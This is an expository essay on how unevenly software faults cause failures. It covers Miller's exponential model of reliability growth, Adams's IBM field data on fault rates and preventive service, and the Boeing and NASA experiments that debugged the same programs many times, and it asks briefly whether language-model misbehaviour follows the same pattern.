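# How unevenly software faults cause failures: a few frequent faults, many rare ones, and whether AI misbehaviour follows the same pattern

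## Faults, failures and the rate at which each fault shows itself

Software reliability engineering is the study of how often programs go wrong in use and how that changes as developers repair them. Any large program contains many faults, which are mistakes in the code that can cause wrong behaviour. Each fault does so at its own rate. One may disrupt work every week, while another may stay in the code for the life of the product without anyone encountering it. In a 1984 study of IBM products, Edward Adams found that these rates differ by orders of magnitude. Because a few faults are frequent and a great many are rare, repairs improve reliability quickly at first and then very slowly.

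Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also behave badly on some inputs and well on others, so one can ask whether their bad behaviour follows the same uneven pattern. Answering this requires clearly defined terms and a model of what happens as developers remove, one by one, faults that cause failures at different rates.

### From a mistake in the code to a failure

Suppose the program in a supermarket till subtracts a discount twice whenever one sale combines a gift card, a returned item and a voucher. The code that causes this is the *fault*, also called a bug, defect, design error or coding mistake. It is in the program from the day a programmer writes it, but has no effect until a sale has that combination. Each sale in which a customer then pays too little is a *failure*, so ten such sales are ten failures caused by one fault.

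Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, place errors between faults and failures. They define an error as a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is dormant until it produces an error and active when it does, and many errors never reach the user. If the customer at the till cancels the sale before paying, the program has held a wrong total for a few seconds without causing a failure. Shape of Code's blog post *Good enough reliability models* lists the same conditions for a user to see a failure: somebody has to make the mistake, an input has to trigger it, and the effect has to travel far enough through the program to become visible.

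The *fault rate*, written λ (lambda), is the expected number of failures that one fault causes per unit of use. If the combination that triggers the failure occurs once in 100,000 sales, and the till handles 10,000 sales a month, then λ is 0.1 failures a month, or one failure every ten months on average. The unit can also be a sale, an hour of running time or a single execution of the program.

The rate depends on the *usage profile*, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs occur, as much as on the code. The same fault has a rate of zero in a shop that sells no gift cards. After Christmas, when many customers return things, its rate goes up although the program hasn't changed. Shape of Code's *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026) describes users as helping to cause failures in this sense, because they choose which functions run and supply the inputs that trigger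 the mistakes. *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) mapped the inputs on which two programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor gave wrong answers. All 30 faults occupied connected regions of the input space rather than scattered points, so if the inputs that occur in practice lie near the edge of such a region, a small shift in them could change the fault's rate a great deal.

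### Why the wait is roughly exponential

Let p be the share of inputs that trigger a fault, and let each input be independent of the ones before it. The first n inputs all miss the fault with probability (1 − p)^n, which is very nearly exp(−pn) for small p. If use is measured in months instead of inputs, a fault with rate λ per month stays hidden for t months with probability exp(−λt). Miller (1985) uses this argument in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, a report for NASA, to justify the exponential waiting time for programs that process separate inputs.

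The till's fault therefore has a 37% chance of staying unseen for ten months, 14% for twenty, and under 1% for fifty. The exponential distribution is also memoryless, so a till that has run for ten months without this failure is exactly as likely to show it in the next month as a new till is.

Frequent faults tend to be found first, even without a skilled tester, because they cause failures more often. Of two faults with rates of 0.1 and 0.001 failures a month, the more frequent one fails first 100 times out of 101. But a hundred faults with a rate of 0.001 each cause as many failures in total as one fault with a rate of 0.1. Some rare faults will therefore turn up early, though nobody can predict which.

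An analysis on Shape of Code looked at how closely the gaps between wrong answers follow an exponential distribution in programs of around 500 lines. Coding agents (language models that write and run code) had produced the programs from one specification, and each program had a million test inputs. In one program, which gave 421 wrong answers, the gaps were nearly exponential. The fitted exponent was 1.07, whereas an exact exponential would have given 1. A mixture of two exponentials, one with short gaps and one with long, also described the data. According to the post, the fit is good because the program is short and does one thing, and larger programs will probably need much more complicated models.

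Independence between inputs is the weaker assumption for any program that monitors the physical world, since a temperature reading, for example, is usually close to the one before it. When Bishop drew each input independently at random, the lengths of the failure-free runs matched a constant chance of failure. When each input instead differed from the last by a small random step, the run lengths followed a power law (their frequency fell as a fixed power of their length), with many short runs and a few extremely long ones. Just after a failure, the inputs are still close to the faulty region and can easily re-enter it. The longer the program then runs correctly, the further the inputs have probably drifted from that region.

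The overall share of failing executions hardly changed between the two tests, but this average doesn't show how failures are spaced. A fault that causes one failure per 1,000 executions on average might cause a single failure about every 1,000 executions, or 100 failures in a row about every 100,000. A user waits far longer for the first failure if failures come in bursts.

This weakens the case for the exponential less than it seems to. Bishop also found that once the inputs had had time to cross their whole range, the chance of failure settled at a constant value well below the average share. Miller argues that the exponential remains a good approximation for a rare fault when the inputs take a random walk, as long as the walk keeps returning to some starting point. If a fault fails in bursts, λ in the model below is best read as the rate at which separate bursts begin.

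### The failure rate when each first failure leads to a fix

Miller's model covers a program whose developers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. Consider one fault with rate λ. After use t it is still in the program with probability exp(−λt), and as long as it is there it adds λ to the program's failure rate. Once it has gone it adds nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore λ·exp(−λt), and the expected failure rate of the whole program is the sum over all faults:

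**expected failure rate after use t = Σ λ·exp(−λt)**

Frequent faults start with a large λ, but the exponential factor quickly shrinks their contribution. Very rare faults nearly all survive, but each contributes little. After use t, the largest contribution to the sum therefore comes from a fault with a rate near 1/t. Whatever the mix of rates, the expected curve falls and gradually flattens. The same formula applies to a program that has already been debugged for some months, with the surviving faults as the starting set.

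The formula rests on assumptions that, as Miller concedes, real software will not meet exactly.

- *Independent faults.* The presence of one fault must not alter the rate of another. At a NASA laboratory G. E. Migneault observed programs that broke this condition: a program with two faults could fail more often than the rates of the two faults, measured separately, add up to.
- *Perfect fixes.* Every first failure has to lead to a repair that removes the fault and adds no new one. Late repairs stretch the curve out, and bad repairs push it back up.
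- *Stable usage.* The usage profile must stay the same throughout. A new group of customers, or a new way of using an old function, can turn a rare fault into a frequent one overnight.

### A program with three classes of fault

A program might have ten faults that each cause 0.1 failures a month, 100 that each cause 0.001, and 1,000 that each cause 0.00001. The three groups cause 1.0, 0.1 and 0.01 failures a month, so the program starts with a total of 1.11. The ten frequent faults are less than 1% of the 1,110 faults but cause 90% of the failures.

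After 100 months the developers have almost certainly fixed all the frequent faults, since each has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of remaining that long. They have also fixed nine or ten of the middling faults and about one of the rare ones. These fixes cover about 20 faults, fewer than 2% of the total, but they have cut the failure rate by 91%, to about 0.10 a month.

In another 100 months of the same work, about ten more faults cause failures and are fixed, but the failure rate falls by only about 9%, from 0.101 to 0.092. Nearly all the faults that developers now encounter cause failures at a hundredth of the rate of those they fixed at the start, so each repair reduces the overall failure rate by a hundredth as much.

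A second program has 1,110 faults, each with a rate of 0.001 a month, so its total rate is also 1.11 a month. The Jelinski–Moranda model, which was in wide use when Miller wrote, assumes that all faults have the same rate. Each fix lowers this program's failure rate by 0.001, so removing a tenth of the faults removes a tenth of the failures. The table follows both programs using expected values from the formula, and the results for any single program would scatter around them.

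| Months of use | Three classes: failures a month | Three classes: faults fixed | Equal rates: failures a month | Equal rates: faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 0 | 1.11 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 7 | 1.10 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 20.5 | 1.00 | 106 |
| 200 | 0.092 | 30 | 0.91 | 201 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 83 | 0.41 | 702 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 205 | 0.00005 | 1,110 |

The three-class program gets down to 0.10 failures a month after 100 months, while the equal-rate program needs about 2,400 months and just over 1,000 fixes to reach the same rate. In the very long run, however, the equal-rate program becomes more reliable. After 10,000 months it almost certainly has no faults left, whereas the three-class program still has about 905, nearly all from the rare class, and fails about once every nine years. A product with a thousand installations can go through 10,000 months of use and repair in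 ten calendar months, as long as the developers learn of every failure and every fix reaches every installation quickly.

An early fall in the failure rate is thus poor evidence of how many faults are left. Someone who watched only the first 100 months of the three-class program, and assumed that every fault had the same rate, would conclude from the 91% drop in failures that 91% of the faults were gone, when in fact under 2% were.

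### A few faults, or a few files?

People often summarise this as an "80/20 rule", which covers two largely unrelated claims. One is that a few faults cause most failures, as the three-class program illustrates. The other is that a few files or modules contain most of the faults. Walkinshaw and Minku (2018), in *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?*, quote both claims within a few lines. They quote Microsoft's chief executive on the share of bugs that cause most errors, and the software engineering researchers Barry Boehm and Victor Basili on the share of modules that produce most defects.

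Neither claim implies the other. The 1,110 faults of the three-class program could each be in a different file, and ten of the faults would still cause 90% of the failures. Conversely, 1,110 faults that all cause failures at the same rate could be in a few badly written files.

Walkinshaw and Minku tested the claim about files on 100 active open-source projects from GitHub. They identified fixes by searching the developers' notes on each change for the words "bug" and "fix", then counted how many fixes changed each file. On average, the most-fixed 20% of files were involved in about 80% of the fixes, as claimed. But a single fix often changes several files, and most of the files changed alongside a frequently fixed one are not in the top 20%. When the researchers counted every file changed in these fixes, 80% of the fixes involved 32% of the files in the median project, and at least 47% in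 a quarter of the projects. They suspect, though they leave this to later work, that many of the most-fixed files are not especially faulty but may have many connections to the rest of the program, so that repairs elsewhere force changes in them.

Counts of fixes don't show how often each fault causes a failure. A fault that caused ten thousand failures before its repair and a fault that caused only one both count as one fix, and a fault that nobody has met isn't counted. Usage may still link the two claims, because faults in frequently run code have more chances to cause failures, which lead to more reports and repairs. Shape of Code describes a small attempt to find that link in Walkinshaw and Minku's data by having two coding agents sort the files of a few projects by what the code does. The agents found at best a mild connection between a file's function and its number of fixes per line.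 Both also pointed out that the data don't include the age of each file, which matters because older files have had longer to collect fixes.

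## Adams's study of IBM products in the field

At IBM, Edward Adams had failure reports traced to the faults behind them and a measure of how much the programs were used over the same period. A researcher needs both to find out how often each fault troubles users. His paper *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* appeared in IBM's research journal in January 1984. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, dates the customer reports Adams used to 1975 through 1980. According to Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, Adams traced every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products to its origin. They describe the products as major systems like MVS (an operating system), Cobol (a programming language) and IMS (a database system).

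### Install every fix, or wait for trouble?

When a supplier learns of a fault after release, it prepares a fix and sends it to customers. In what Adams calls preventive service, a customer installs the fix before the fault has caused a failure there. In corrective service, the customer waits for a failure and then installs the fix for that one fault. Preventive service avoids some failures, but the supplier has to prepare and distribute the fixes, customers have to spend time installing them, and a fix may itself contain a mistake.

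The value of a fix to a customer depends on how many failures the fault would otherwise have caused the customer, and thus on λ, the rate at which the fault causes failures. Adams therefore modelled problems as a random process in execution time, in which each fault has its own rate and the rates follow a distribution across a product's faults.

If a fault has plenty of reports, dividing the number of failures by the total time in use gives an estimate of its failure rate. A product that runs at 1,000 sites for two years accumulates 2,000 installation-years of use. If customers report 40 failures from one fault in that time, the fault causes 0.02 failures per installation-year. Its mean time to failure is the inverse of that rate, or 50 years.

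A mean time to failure of 5,000 years is meaningful, even though no installation has run for that long, because use adds up across installations. Ten thousand installations accumulate 10,000 years of use in a calendar year, so a fault with this mean time to failure should appear about twice a year among them. The chance that at least one customer meets it within the year is 86%, but the chance that any particular customer meets it within ten years is only 0.2%. IBM could therefore keep receiving reports of faults that hardly any of its customers would ever see. With 100 installations, the same fault would appear about once in 50 years, probably after everyone had stopped using the product.

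### Eight classes of fault

Adams's results form a table with eight classes of fault, whose mean times to failure run from 19 months (1.58 years) to 60,000 months (5,000 years). Each class fails about 3.2 times less often than the one before it, so two steps make a factor of ten. The copy in Cobb and Mills gives these percentages of each product's faults:

| Product | 1.58 years | 5 years | 15.8 years | 50 years | 158 years | 500 years | 1,580 years | 5,000 years |
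|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 17.8 | 28.8 | 34.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 18.2 | 28.0 | 34.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 18.0 | 28.5 | 33.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 11.9 | 18.7 | 28.5 | 34.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 18.4 | 28.5 | 34.2 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 11.5 | 20.1 | 28.2 | 32.0 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 18.5 | 28.5 | 34.0 |
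| 8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 18.4 | 27.1 | 31.9 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 31.2 |

Each class's share of failures is its percentage of faults divided by its mean time to failure, rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%. The next table shows this calculation for the average of the nine products, weighted equally. Its last column applies the fleet arithmetic to one fault of each class.

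| Mean time to failure | Share of faults | Share of expected failures | Failures a year from one such fault at 10,000 installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 months (1.58 years) | 0.5% | 34.7% | 6,300 |
| 60 months (5 years) | 1.1% | 23.6% | 2,000 |
| 190 months (15.8 years) | 2.5% | 16.9% | 630 |
| 600 months (50 years) | 5.2% | 11.1% | 200 |
| 1,900 months (158 years) | 10.6% | 7.2% | 63 |
| 6,000 months (500 years) | 18.7% | 4.0% | 20 |
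| 19,000 months (1,580 years) | 28.2% | 1.9% | 6 |
| 60,000 months (5,000 years) | 33.3% | 0.7% | 2 |

Faults with a mean time to failure of five years or less make up 1.6% of the faults and cause 58% of the failures. Those with a mean time of 1,580 years or more make up over 61% of the faults and cause less than 3% of the failures. Cobb and Mills give 53.7% instead of 58% because their averages for the two most frequent classes, 0.4 and 1.0, are slightly below the actual means.

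Cobb and Mills find it remarkable that such different products have such similar distributions. The rare end is almost the same in every product, with 31% to 34% of faults in the 5,000-year class. The frequent end, which causes most of the failures, varies much more. The share of 1.58-year faults ranges from zero in product 9 to 1.1% in product 8, and faults of five years or less cause 21% of the failures in product 9 but 69% in product 8.

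Few comparable field figures exist. *Measurement of failure rate in widely distributed software*, a study of a product with several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of customers, reports that the industry lacked even order-of-magnitude failure rates. It puts the mean time between failures perceived by a customer at about four years for one release and two years for the next. If the units are comparable, a single fault from Adams's most frequent class would cause failures more often than that whole product did, so such faults are unlikely to have lasted long in it.

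### A third of the faults, or a third of the reports?

Later writers quote the 33% in the rarest class in two incompatible ways. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that about one third of the *faults* caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Ladkin writes that one third of the *reports* concerned faults this rare. Cobb and Mills use both readings, first labelling the numbers as percentages of failures and a few lines later treating them as percentages of the fixes made.

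The two readings give very different results, because one 1.58-year fault produces as many failures as about 3,000 faults of the 5,000-year class. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive service comes from removing a relatively small number of high-rate faults, which fits only if the percentages are shares of faults. In that case, faults of five years or less cause 58% of the failures. If the percentages were shares of reported failures, those faults would cause 1.6%, and customers would hardly notice if all of them were removed. There would also have to be around 200,000 faults in the rarest class for every one in the most frequent. The row of failure probabilities that Cobb and Mills add to the table is also correct only if the percentages count faults.

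So Littlewood and Strigini are right. Ladkin's wording could be defended if each fault had been counted only once, when it was first reported. But then the reports would no longer measure how often customers experienced failures, which is what Ladkin uses them for. He argues that the best statistical testing finds only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours of operation. Since a third of the reports concerned much rarer faults, he infers that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of the failures.

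The rarest class causes under 1% of failures, so the argument fails as stated, but its conclusion holds for a different reason. Ladkin's limit of 100,000 hours, about 11 years of continuous running, is too short to find the faults in six of the eight classes, not just the rarest. Testing up to that limit would therefore miss 98% of the program's faults, which cause 42% of its failures, and find the faults that cause the other 58%.

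The units also change in retelling. Martyn (2021), in *Analysis of some Work Breakdown Structure projects*, a message to a system safety mailing list, calls Adams's paper the only analysis of the kind he has seen and recalls that many faults appeared only once in tens of thousands of hours. In Adams's table, faults in the rare classes each cause a failure once in tens of thousands of *months*, about 730 times as long. Intervals of tens of thousands of hours belong to the two most frequent classes.

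The distinction between faults and failures determines where testing effort should go. Cobb and Mills use Adams's data to argue for Cleanroom, a development method that Mills, Dyer and Linger presented in *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (1987). Cleanroom testers choose test cases at random according to expected use, so they tend to find faults in proportion to how often those faults cause failures. Cobb and Mills compare this with coverage testing, which must run every path through the program and which they assume is as likely to find a rare fault as a frequent one. On that assumption, most of the faults coverage testing finds would come from the two rarest classes, and fixing them would hardly change the failure rate.

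They calculate that usage testing is 21 times as effective. Comparing the failure rate that an average fix removes, using the figures in the table, gives a factor of about 30. Both figures probably overstate the advantage of usage testing, because a fault that many inputs trigger is easier to find by any method, including one that ignores how customers use the program.

### What a late fix is worth

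Adams concluded that the few high-rate faults are found early in the code's service life. He judged that once the code has had hundreds of months of use, the typical customer would do better to rely on corrective service for most faults found after that.

With 300 installations, a product reaches 300 months of use in one calendar month. The formula for exponential waiting times shows how much changes in that time. Suppose that the average percentages above describe the faults in a product at release, and that each fault becomes known when it first causes a failure at any installation. The value of the next fix to be issued then falls as follows:

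| Total use so far, all installations together | Faults already found | Average rate of the next fault to be found | Fixes a customer must install to avoid one failure in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | One failure in 3.6 years | Fewer than 1 |
| 300 months | 9% | One failure in 53 years | 11 |
| 3,000 months | 31% | One failure in 370 years | 75 |
| 30,000 months | 74% | One failure in 2,200 years | 440 |

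A customer who installs the first fix can expect to avoid more than one failure over the next five years. After 300 months of total use, a new fix prevents only about a tenth of a failure, and the customer still has to install it, probably stopping the system to do so, and check that everything works. By then the faults already found account for 77% of the original failure rate, so a customer who has installed their fixes has most of the benefit that preventive service can offer.

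*Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* points out that the rare faults that remain still matter as a group. A thousand faults of the 5,000-year class would together cause one failure every five years at each site. But the customer would have to install all thousand fixes to prevent that failure through preventive service, whereas corrective service requires only one fix after the failure has happened.

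Fixes can also introduce new faults, which further weakens the case for installing them. A fault that has stayed hidden through years of use at many sites is almost certainly rare, but a new one introduced by a fix may be frequent. If new faults have the same mix of rates as the original ones, each causes on average one failure in 107 years. After 3,000 months of total use, installing the next fix does more harm than good if over 29% of fixes introduce a new fault. After 30,000 months, about 5% is enough, even if the customer's labour costs nothing.

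It is harder to establish how often IBM's fixes caused new problems. Cobb and Mills assert that Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts to fix something else. In his own summary, Adams claims only that preventive service can cause additional problems through design errors that the fixes introduce. The stronger claim deserves some caution because it supports Cobb and Mills's argument for a method that replaces debugging with logical proof.

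Littlewood and Strigini write that in critical systems there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. Customers who wait to install a fix benefit because others will have tried it first. But some customers have to go first, so the advice to wait can't suit everyone equally well.

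It also treats all failures as equally serious. A bank that could lose a day's transactions to a fault may reasonably install the fix even if the fault has a mean time to failure of 500 years. Adams's advice concerns most faults and the typical user, so it is consistent with some rare faults being worth fixing everywhere.

### How firm are the rates?

Two reports of a fault in 10,000 installation-years suggest a mean time to failure of 5,000 years, but by the usual statistics of rare events they are compatible at 95% confidence with any value from about 1,400 to 41,000 years. For a single report in the same period, the range is 1,800 to nearly 400,000 years. This evidence is too weak to assign a particular fault to the 5,000-year class with confidence. The reports can support conclusions about many faults together, because the numbers of faults with one, two or fifty reports depend on how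 the failure rates are spread.

A fault is noticed only after it causes a failure, so the rare faults that are noticed look more frequent than they are. Suppose a product has 1,000 faults, each with a mean time to failure of 5,000 years, and has had 500 installation-years of use. About 95 of the faults will have caused a failure, nearly all just once. Dividing 500 years by one failure gives each of these an estimated mean time to failure of 500 years, a tenth of the true value. A model that uses a distribution of failure rates, as Adams's does, can allow for the other 905 or so faults, but only by assuming something about the shape of the distribution where there is little data.

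The products may agree so closely at the rare end partly because of such an assumption. If each product had 500 known faults, chance alone would give the shares in the 5,000-year class a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The nine values in the table have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, even though the reports give the weakest evidence for this class. Either each product had far more than 500 known faults, or the same fitted curve smoothed all nine values.

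Customers also don't report every failure. If they reported one in ten, whatever the fault, every true rate would be ten times higher and the rarest class would fail once in 500 years, but the shares of faults and failures would stay the same. Uneven reporting is a bigger problem because it distorts the spread of rates. Customers who have learned to avoid a familiar problem stop reporting it, which makes frequent faults look rarer and the spread too narrow. An operator may also not report a failure that happened once and never came back, which makes rare faults look even rarer and the spread too wide. But the most frequent class in the table fails about 3,000 times as often as the rarest, and reporting would have to vary enormously from fault to fault to account for that difference.

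A mean time to failure of 5,000 years also depends on the assumption that a year of use at one site is equivalent to a year at any other. Two failures a year across 10,000 installations give that average, but they could come from 10,000 customers who each run a tiny risk, or from one customer with an unusual configuration who meets the fault every six months while the other 9,999 never will. Usage profiles vary between customers, and Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another. The 5,000-year figure therefore describes IBM's customers taken together and may not describe any individual customer.

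On balance, this strengthens the case for corrective service. If a fault is confined to a few unusual sites, the fix is no use to everyone else, and the customers who need it will find out when the failure occurs. But once those customers have met the fault, they should expect it again much sooner than they would predict from the average.

The share of rare faults is the least certain number in the table, because faults that caused no failures during the period left no reports. From the most frequent class to the 158-year class, the number of faults slightly more than doubles at each step. This roughly fits a power law, which one could extend to failure rates too low to observe. After the 158-year class, however, the growth slows, and the last step adds only 18%. Rare faults may be less numerous than a power law would predict, or many of them may not yet have caused a failure.

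As a rough calculation, suppose the number of faults grows by a factor of 2.1 at every step beyond the 158-year class, and that this continues for three classes past the 5,000-year class, down to faults that fail once in 158,000 years. Those three extra classes would hold 89% of all the faults in the program and cause under 3% of the failures. A small minority of faults would still cause most of the failures, but the statement that a third of the faults belong to the 5,000-year class would be badly wrong.

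Adams's service advice depends only on his finding about failures. Estimating how many faults are left, or how fast reliability will grow after years of repair, requires knowing the shape of the distribution among the rarest faults. Robert Mullen later fitted a log-normal curve to the same data for this purpose. To measure the rate of an individual fault directly, researchers need a program that they can run until it fails and then debug, many times from the same starting point. Experiments at Boeing and NASA provided this.

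## Boeing and NASA experiments that debugged the same program many times

In ordinary debugging, the developer removes each fault after its first failure, so each fault yields only one waiting time, which is weak evidence of its failure rate. If a fault first causes a failure after 1,000 executions, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from one failure in 40,000 executions to one in 270.

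Phyllis Nagel and James Skrivan of the aircraft maker Boeing got round this by debugging the same program 50 times under a NASA contract. For each new round, they restored the original version with all its faults and used new random inputs. If a fault turns up in every round, the 95% range shrinks to between 26% below the estimate and 30% above it. *Software reliability* (Nagel and Skrivan, 1982) covers the first six programs. *Software Reliability* (Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan, 1984) adds six more and retests two of the original ones with different inputs.

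### One round of debugging, repeated 50 times

Each program went through the same steps:

1. A programmer writes it from a fixed specification. Once it compiles and passes a few set test cases, the experimenters keep a copy as the starting version.
2. A computer draws an input at random from a chosen usage profile. It runs the input through the new program and through an older program for the same task that people have used for some time. If the outputs differ, or the operating system reports an error, the new program has failed.
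3. The experimenters note which fault caused the failure and how many executions have passed since the last one. They fix the fault, check that the program now handles the failing input and still passes the set test cases, and carry on.
4. The round ends when a fault turns up that would cost too much to fix, or when the program reaches a limit on executions.
5. The experimenters restore the starting version and begin again with new random inputs.

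They estimate a fault's rate by dividing the number of rounds in which it caused a failure by the number of executions, over all 50 rounds, run while it was still in the program. One fault, for example, caused a failure in 6 rounds and was present for about 246,000 executions, which gives one failure in 41,000. The count includes every execution from the 44 rounds in which the fault caused no failure, since leaving them out would make it look far more frequent than it is.

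Adams had only customers' reports, and he had to assume a distribution to estimate the rates of faults that had hardly appeared. In the Boeing experiments, the computer counted every execution, and a failure went unnoticed only if the older program made the same mistake. The experimenters also chose the usage profile, so they knew it exactly.

### Fifteen faults in one program

The programmers ranged from a recent graduate to one with over 20 years' experience, known only as D. D wrote a program for an Earth-satellite problem, whose inputs are three points on the Earth's surface and an angle. It was in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions and easy to get wrong. The 50 rounds exposed 15 faults:

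| Mistake | Rounds with a failure (of 50) | One failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign for a compass bearing | 50 | 2 executions |
| Solutions of a quadratic equation not checked properly | 50 | 3 |
| Wrong test of angles when calculating intersections | 50 | 36 |
| Bearing wrong by a multiple of 180° | 50 | 130 |
| Two intersection points in the wrong order | 50 | 140 |
| Bearing wrong when the path crosses a pole | 43 | 1,500 |
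| Division by zero: second refinement of the fix | 46 | 3,500 |
| Division by zero: first refinement of the fix | 34 | 5,700 |
| Division by zero | 28 | 5,900 |
| Bearing of −180° instead of +180° | 6 | 41,000 |
| Result inaccurate by more than 1% | 3 | 83,000 |
| Intersection at a tangent point missed | 2 | 125,000 |
| Three other mistakes | 1 each | 250,000 each |

The most frequent fault causes failures over 100,000 times as often as any of the last three. The top two faults exaggerate the spread, since a program that fails in 70% of executions is far from ready for use, but without them the range is still almost 7,000 to one. The rates at the bottom of the table are rough because each is based on only a few failures.

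In every program where the experimenters found several faults, the faults' failure rates varied widely. Nagel and Skrivan concluded that this invalidated many of the reliability models popular at the time. The Jelinski–Moranda model is clearly one of these, because it assumes that all faults have the same rate.

Three of D's 15 faults are refinements of earlier fixes, as are four of the 13 faults in another programmer's assembly-language program for the same problem. In these 7 of 28 cases, the first repair apparently didn't cover every input it should have, even though the experimenters had checked it against the failing input and the set test cases. Miller's formula assumes perfect fixes, but some fixes seem to have been imperfect even in these programs, which were small enough for one person to write.

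### A nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale

The experimenters also estimated the whole program's failure rate after each fix, averaging over the rounds because different rounds may have removed different faults by then. D's program failed in 70% of executions at the start, 41% after one fix, 4% after two and 0.033% after seven. If the initial failures had been split equally among 15 faults, seven fixes would have lowered the rate only to 37%.

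On a logarithmic scale these values lie close to a straight line, and each fix cuts the failure rate to about a third on average. Such a line arises if each fault's failure rate is a fixed fraction of the one before, and the faults appear roughly in order from most to least frequent. Across the programs in both studies, excluding two problems that were too simple, a fix typically cut the failure rate to between 22% and 61% of its previous value.

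The nearly straight line describes the average course of debugging well, but it is a poor guide to the effect of the next fix. A program by programmer E still failed in 6% of executions after three fixes, but in only 0.08% after four. Nagel and colleagues extended the line to forecast the failure rate after the next fix. Their forecast for one partly repaired version of E's program was 30 times too high, and only about half of their 15 forecasts fell inside the 95% range of the measured rate.

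Programmers' experience seemed to affect a program's initial failure rate more than how steeply that rate fell as faults were fixed. Four people each wrote a program for a missile-tracking problem. The least experienced programmer's version initially failed in 98% of executions and programmer D's in 0.13%, yet later fixes cut both rates by similar proportions. The paper calls this finding very tentative, and it has to be with only one program per person.

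### The same programs with different inputs

To measure the effect of the usage profile, the Boeing team reused two programs for the Earth-satellite problem, written by programmers A and B. In the first study, the team had spread the points evenly over the globe. In the second, it put more of them at or near the equator and left the programs unchanged.

| | Points spread evenly: one failure in | More points near the equator: one failure in |
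|---|---|---|
| A's program, all faults present | 4.0 executions | 3.7 executions |
| A's program, fault 5 | about 95 | none in 6,425 |
| A's program, fault 6 | 86 | 310 |
| A's program, fault 9 | 5,100 | 920 |
| B's program, all faults present | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| B's program, fault 2 | 12 | 79 |
| B's program, after one fix | 9.6 | 49 |

Under the new profile, several faults caused failures about as often as before, but others did so five or six times more or less often. Fault 5 caused none, so testing A's program only with the new profile would not have revealed it.

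The failure rate of each complete program barely changed between the two profiles, because one very frequent fault caused most of its failures under both. The profiles differed once that fault was removed. After one fix, B's program failed one-fifth as often when more of the points were near the equator. A stable total failure rate is therefore weak evidence that a new group of users meets the same faults as the old one.

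The line on the logarithmic scale kept its general shape under the new profile. The team had wondered whether more uniform inputs would make it straighter, but found little evidence that they did.

### Radar-tracking programs and faults that interact

NASA then had the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina repeat the experiment with three programs for a radar-tracking problem. *An experiment in software reliability* (Dunham and Pierce, 1986) again found very unequal fault rates and a roughly straight line. *An Experiment in Software Reliability* (Dunham and Lauterbach, 1988) automated the procedure with a tool that recognised each failure and applied the stored fix. It ran 100 rounds of up to 10,000 executions each.

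One of their programs had 11 faults. The most frequent caused 100 failures in 109 executions, and the rarest caused one failure in 994,072 executions. A standard statistical test for equal rates gave a value of about 6,975, compared with about 10 if the rates had been equal. The faults also appeared in a fairly fixed order, as expected with such different rates. Different combinations of fixes could have produced 4,095 partly repaired versions of this program, but only 45 occurred in the 100 rounds.

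The experimenters discovered by accident that some failures went away if they applied either of two unrelated fixes. A programmer who debugs a program once would probably apply the first fix that worked and never learn of the other.

Dunham and Lauterbach tested one such pair, faults 7 and 8, by running 1.72 million inputs through versions of the program with one or both faults. Fault 7 alone caused 1,607 failures and fault 8 alone caused 1,502, for a total of 3,109. The version with both faults failed 5,021 times, over 60% more than that total.

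The two faults also partly hide each other. With both present, the program gave the right answer on 1,944 inputs that failed with at least one of the faults on its own. If a developer correctly removes fault 7, failures drop from 5,021 to 1,502, but 1,471 of those 1,502 occur on inputs that the program handled correctly before the repair. To the developer, and to any customer who meets one of these new failures, the fix will seem to have broken something. This may explain some of the trouble that people blame on bad fixes, although nobody has measured how much.

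Dunham and Lauterbach point out that with another pair, the hiding could outweigh the added failures, so a correct fix would raise the failure rate. Interacting faults break Miller's assumption of independence. How much that matters depends on how common such pairs are, which the experiment could not establish. Dunham and Pierce suggest that interacting faults may help explain why some programs become less reliable over time.

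It was sometimes unclear what counted as a fault. Programmers had recorded 20 faults in another of the three programs, but three turned out not to exist. For example, in five rounds of the earlier, manual experiment, somebody had applied a fix for a supposed fault together with another fix. When the researchers reran those inputs, the other fix was enough by itself, and the fix for the supposed fault had no effect.

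### How far small programs can take the argument

In his Shape of Code blog post *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018), Derek Jones picks Nagel and Skrivan's report as the one to read, partly because other people repeated the work. He notes that replication is very rare in software engineering. But the repetitions were less independent than they look, because Boeing had already used the radar-tracking problem.

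In a second report, the North Carolina team describes testing a different kind of program, one for controlling an aircraft's pitch, and finding only four faults, all in one version (Dunham and Pierce, 1986). Boeing also tried a new kind of problem, grouping points into clusters. It found one fault in each of two programs and then saw no more failures in 47,000 executions.

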